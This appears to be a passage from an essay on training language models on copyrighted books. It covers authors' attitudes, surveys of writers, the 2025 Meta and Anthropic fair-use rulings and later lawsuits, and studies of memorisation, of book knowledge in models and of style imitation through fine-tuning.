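Thea Lim (2025), in *My Book Was Stolen by an AI Company*, starts from a position close to Bogost's but ends far from it. Her 2018 novel was in Books3. She does not regard her stories as property, and thinks a story is unfinished until a reader completes it. She quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who said that once you publish something everybody is free to do as they please with it, but adds that Arendt did not have Mark Zuckerberg in mind.

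Lim is uneasy about the lawsuits because they rest on copyright, which treats a novel as a source of revenue and puts writers on the same side as companies that profit from restricting access. Her main example is academic publishing. A print book that costs Manchester University's library £75 can cost £975 as an ebook for up to three users. LibGen exists largely for students and researchers who cannot afford such prices, and she blames Meta for raiding it. She also thinks authors have been too quick to see themselves as special victims, when AI threatens many other workers.

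Lim's alternative is public ownership. Artists would give their work to everyone in return for a guaranteed income, and governments would run AI as a utility, like the electricity grid. None of this looks likely soon, and she acknowledges that it may sound outlandish. But she identifies that Bogost's generosity depends on financial security. She writes that her art feels to her like "What I make is yours", and that she would give it away if she could afford to.

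### What writers say when someone asks them

Gero and colleagues interviewed 33 creative writers for about an hour each. They recruited them through their own contacts, cold emails, online forums and recommendations from earlier interviewees, and deliberately looked for variety. The group included novelists, poets, memoirists and writers of fan fiction, and eleven earned most of their income from creative writing. The interviewers asked how each writer felt about the use of creative writing to train a model. They then asked whether it would matter if the model was built by a university or by a non-profit that gave it away, or if people used it for business emails or for writing novels. The researchers sorted the answers into themes during the study and revised their questions five times.

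Most of the writers did not oppose training in principle. They expected other people to learn from their books and even imitate them, and some felt ambivalent or positive about training for that reason. One science fiction novelist said nothing made them happier than seeing people make other things from their work. Another novelist, who had never used a language model, thought that influencing how such a model "thinks" might be a better claim to a place in history than an encyclopedia entry.

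They objected mostly to the companies and the terms. Professional writers were the most likely to want pay. Several writers would have been glad to help a model that taught people to read. A fantasy novelist might have agreed if nobody could use the model to write competing novels, but thought that condition impossible to enforce. A poet would have held back newer work until it had earned what it could.

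Some writers objected for reasons unrelated to money. One had published essays throughout several gender transitions and was comfortable with people finding the old ones online, where they could see when each was written. A model would strip that information away, and the writer feared that someone could then use the words against other trans people. Bogost celebrates books moving into new contexts, but this writer trusted readers to handle that only if they could tell where the words had come from.

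Several interviewees recognized that a fair share of the proceeds might be tiny, and one journalist did not want "a check for 23 cents". A novelist said credit seemed equally futile because nobody would read a list of 864,000 names.

These interviews are good evidence about the kinds of reasons writers have, and they count against Bogost's suggestion that resenting Meta means resenting unexpected readers in general. They cannot show how common each view is, because the thirty-three writers interviewed were all from the United States or Canada and many were reached through acquaintances. Most were also responding to hypothetical offers, and people may answer differently when offered a real contract.

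Larger surveys give rough numbers. Gero and colleagues cite an Authors Guild poll of 2,400 members in late 2023, which found almost universal opposition to training without permission. In Britain, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society surveyed 13,574 of its members. Publishers Weekly reports that 77% did not know whether anyone had trained AI on their work. Many were open to it on conditions, with 91% wanting to be asked, 96% wanting fair pay and 87% wanting credit. About 81% would welcome a collective licence, under which one body negotiates and collects payment for everybody. These authors are probably a little more enthusiastic about that idea than writers generally, since they had already joined a society that collects licence fees.

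## What the rulings and studies since 2023 show

### Infringement in the courts

Bogost left the question of infringement to the courts. In June 2025 two federal judges in northern California ruled, within two days of each other, that training a language model on books was fair use in the case before them. They disagreed about pirated copies and about harm to the market for books.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court, N.D. California, ruled in a case brought by thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books. It had first tried to buy licences from publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors usually hold the rights for AI training, no organisation licensed those rights collectively, and only one publisher named a price.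 In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the books it had downloaded from LibGen instead.

Chhabria considered the four factors of fair use. The purpose of the copying favoured Meta, because people use LLaMA to edit emails or translate text, whereas they read novels for entertainment or education. The creative nature of the books favoured the authors, but this factor rarely decides a case. Copying whole books did not count against Meta, because whole books train a model better than partial ones. The fourth factor, which courts treat as the most important, is the effect on the market for the originals.

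The authors argued that LLaMA could reproduce their text and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected the first argument because no expert had got the model to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. He rejected the second because anyone who relies on fair use has not paid a fee, so authors would win every case if lost fees counted.

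Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, was much stronger. A model trained on biographies of Lyndon Johnson can produce any number of new ones, which may take sales from the less famous human-written biographies without copying a sentence. The thirteen authors had barely mentioned this argument and had no evidence for it, so Meta won. Chhabria still wrote that training on protected books without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, and that his ruling affected only these thirteen people. Publishers Weekly quotes his prediction that authors with better evidence of market harm "will often win".

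Judge William Alsup had ruled two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case against the maker of the Claude models. According to the American Association of University Professors' *Intellectual Property and Brainpower Versus AI in Academic Publishing*, he called the training "exceedingly transformative" and approved of scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. He was not worried about a flood of competing books, which he compared to the result of teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria thought this was a bad comparison because one person with a language model can produce far more books than any former pupil.

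Alsup was stricter about piracy. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, and he ordered a trial over them. Meta (2026) says in a court filing that the results differed because Anthropic had kept its files as a permanent library for many purposes, while Meta had used its downloads only to develop AI models. That fairly describes how Alsup decided the case, but he also wrote that pirating books a company could have bought was "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company trained on the files and deleted them immediately. He added that he did not need to rely on that rule.

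In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement covering fewer than half a million works, or a little over $3,000 per work before costs. The payment is for downloading the works, since Alsup had already allowed the training. The settlement therefore gives some support to Eric Rauchway's narrow complaint that Meta should at least have bought his books, but none to a novelist who objects to a company training a model on a copy it paid for.

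In May 2026 the thriller writer Scott Turow and five publishers (Hachette, Macmillan, McGraw Hill, Elsevier and Cengage) sued Meta and Zuckerberg in New York. According to Michigan Public's *Scott Turow's latest real-life legal thriller* (2026), the complaint quotes a Meta employee warning that if the company licensed even one book, it could no longer rely on its fair use strategy. The plaintiffs want damages, an order to stop, and the destruction of all infringing copies. Meta says it will fight the case aggressively.

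Turow and the publishers hope to represent every owner of a registered copyright in a book with an ISBN. If a judge agrees, the class may well include Bogost, although nobody will have asked him. Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance similarly objected that three writers in the Anthropic case represented a huge number of rights holders who had no real say. Authors were included in that settlement unless they opted out. The AI companies and the plaintiffs suing them have both found it impractical to ask every author first.

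Kadrey's case is still open. The authors also accuse Meta of distributing their books, because the file-sharing software it used can upload pieces of a file to other people while downloading the rest. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reported that in June 2026 several of them asked Chhabria to let them appeal early, so that a higher court could decide whether piracy rules out fair use altogether. Meta opposed the request and pointed out that the authors were saving market dilution, the harder question, for a later appeal.

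Chhabria has set the first trial over Meta's book piracy, in a suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, for 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026) describes complaints from October that accuse Meta of piracy and also of buying and scanning print books in 2025 to train a newer model, Muse Spark. These authors are therefore also contesting buying and scanning, which Alsup had considered lawful.

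### Reading and memorising

Defenders of training, including Masnick, often compare it to reading, which makes it sound harmless. In Kadrey's case, law professors who supported the authors used the same comparison against Meta. They argued that if a model reads a book much as a person does, then Meta used the books for their ordinary purpose and the use was not transformative. That argument could have defeated Meta's defence, but Chhabria replied that people do not read by guessing missing words billions of times.

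Researchers can measure at least one part of the comparison, how much of a book's exact wording the model retains. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 titles from Books3 on 14 models that anyone can download. They chose half the titles at random. The rest included bestsellers, obscure books and works by the authors suing Meta.

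For each book, they gave a model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters further on and did the same again, all the way to the end. The probability of a correct continuation is a product of fifty others:

$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{50} p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{all preceding tokens})$$

This probability is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would have only about a 0.5% chance of getting all fifty right. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the chance was at least 0.1%. To check that this threshold was not too low, they tested books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in them came close to it.

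The results varied widely. The table shows how much of each of two novels fell within passages that a model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, and Pythia is a model that EleutherAI trained on the Pile.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| LLaMA 1 (65 billion) | 25.5% | 0.3% |
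| Pythia (12 billion) | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole of *Harry Potter* from only its first few words. Yet it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from across Books3, so an average would make the problem look negligible. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. Models seem to memorise more of famous books because other websites quote them so often, but fame is not the only cause. Llama 3.1 had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while Chinese models of similar size had memorised 4% and 6%. Newer versions of Llama generally memorised more than older ones.

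Cooper and colleagues largely confirm what Chhabria heard about the thirteen authors' books, with at least one exception. Llama 3.1 had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, who was among the plaintiffs. The experts in the lawsuit may have missed this because they tested models that Meta had trained further to stop them from reciting, whereas the researchers used models that simply continue a text. (The ruling lists one of the paper's authors, the law professor Mark Lemley, among Meta's lawyers, though the findings are awkward for both sides.)

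For most books, the comparison with reading holds on this test, since the model keeps little of the exact wording. A specialised academic book such as *Persuasive Games* would probably fall into this group. The comparison fails for *Harry Potter*, because the model has memorised it and, unlike a person who can recite a novel, can be downloaded. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model like Llama 3.1 may count as an unlawful copy of the few books it has memorised, and that every download may distribute another copy. They also think class actions are a poor fit for such claims, because each book has to be tested separately.

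### What a model knows of a little-read book

A model can learn something from a book without memorising its sentences. Bogost hopes his books convey ideas, and training might bring those ideas to people who would never open the books. Some publishers share this hope. According to the AAUP, Barbara Kline Pope, who runs Johns Hopkins University Press, said in 2024 that she sometimes thinks obscurity is a bigger worry than piracy.

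Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, studied how a book's inclusion in Books3 affects a model's knowledge of it. They took up to 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. Each passage contained one name, which they hid and asked the model to supply. For example, a model that knew Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief* might identify Grover as the character pulling his feet up onto a branch.

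The books in Books3 might also be the better-known ones, so comparing the two halves directly would be misleading. The researchers instead used the year of publication. Books3 has many books from 2011 to 2014 and few from after 2018, mainly because of when its pirate source was most active, so a book's chance of inclusion depended partly on its date. If models did unusually well on books from the years that Books3 covers best, inclusion was a likely reason.

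GPT-3.5 guessed about 12 names in 100 correctly, and inclusion in Books3 added nearly three more, a relative gain of 23%. The gain was 21% for GPT-4o and between 7% and 9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model. The smallest Llama model gained nothing. Inclusion helped most with books that had few reviews on Goodreads. Jia and Nagaraj suggest that a model can learn about a popular book from summaries and reviews, but has few other sources for an obscure one. That is consistent with the memorisation results. Models memorise the most text from famous books, but one more copy of a famous book adds little. Inclusion seemed to lower the score for the most popular books, and the researchers could not explain why.

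The true effect may be larger than these figures. Jia and Nagaraj took the full text of all their test books from LibGen, including those missing from Books3. Meta and Anthropic had also downloaded LibGen. If their models trained on the comparison books as well, the measured difference between the two groups would be too small. That could be why Llama and Claude scored higher than the GPT models overall but gained less from Books3.

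Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that the paper calls this test a measure of "performance". He argues that filling in a name shows that a model has seen a particular text but reveals almost nothing about whether it can summarise, translate or reason. He is right, and his point applies equally to Bogost's hope. A model could fill in "Grover" correctly without being able to explain what the novel is about, or explain Bogost's theory of play without recalling any name from his book.

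For an idea to reach a new reader, someone has to ask a relevant question and the model has to mention the idea in its answer. Most authors would also want the model to credit them. A better experiment would ask two models ordinary questions about a subject, after training only one of them on an obscure book that contains an unusual idea about it. Until someone tries this, the most that Bogost can take from *Cloze Encounters* is that a little-read book does affect a model trained on it, and more than its obscurity might suggest.

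### Readers and income

Evidence for market dilution would have to show that machine-written books take sales from human-written ones. The best-known experiment on the subject comes close to showing this but does not. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions and sample passages.

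The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's writing. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow body of text. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public compared the passages in pairs without knowing which came from a machine.

When the models had only the instructions, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers already thought the machines wrote slightly better. After fine-tuning, the experts judged the machine's passage to be the better written in about 58% of comparisons and the general readers in about 70%. Both groups also thought it was closer to the author's style. Software for detecting machine-written text caught 97% of the first set of passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a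 median of $81, whereas the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. (The $81 does not cover the work of turning raw output into a readable book.)

Chakrabarty and colleagues see this as evidence of market harm and disagree with Chhabria's view that established authors with loyal readers have little to fear. Such authors sell a distinctive style, which a cheap model can now imitate. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI-written passages. All the models in the experiment are now more than two years old, so current ones would probably do better.

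Preferring one anonymous passage to another does not show which book a reader would buy, though. People choose novels partly by the author's name, and nobody in the experiment saw a name or a price. The passages were only a page or two long, and a model that can write a good page may not be able to write a good novel. The human passages were also imitations, so readers never compared a machine's writing with Atwood's own. The researchers acknowledge that readers might choose differently if they knew a machine had written the text, but add that they could still buy it if the price were low enough.

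Even a proven loss of sales would not be enough for Chhabria, who also wanted to know how the market would differ if companies could not copy the plaintiffs' books. The strongest results in this experiment came from fine-tuning on one author's complete works, which is very different from including 191,000 books in a much larger training mixture. The researchers think such fine-tuning should not be fair use when the aim is to imitate the author, and that general training has a stronger claim to fair use. They also tried a Llama model, but left it out because it followed long instructions badly. The experiment therefore supports a case against someone who builds a model to imitate Atwood more than it supports the case against Meta over Books3.

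Better evidence may be hard to get. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in three cases asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on subjects including how well their models write literature, and that a judge denied the request in September 2026. Sales figures for human-written books in the genres that AI imitates most easily, such as romance, would be even more useful, but researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes what people read.

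Licensing could bring writers some income, but the early prices are low. In 2025, Johns Hopkins University Press told its authors that it planned to license their older books to AI companies. Estimates came to less than $100 a book, according to the AAUP. By those estimates, a book that Anthropic pirated may bring in about thirty times as much as a licensed one.
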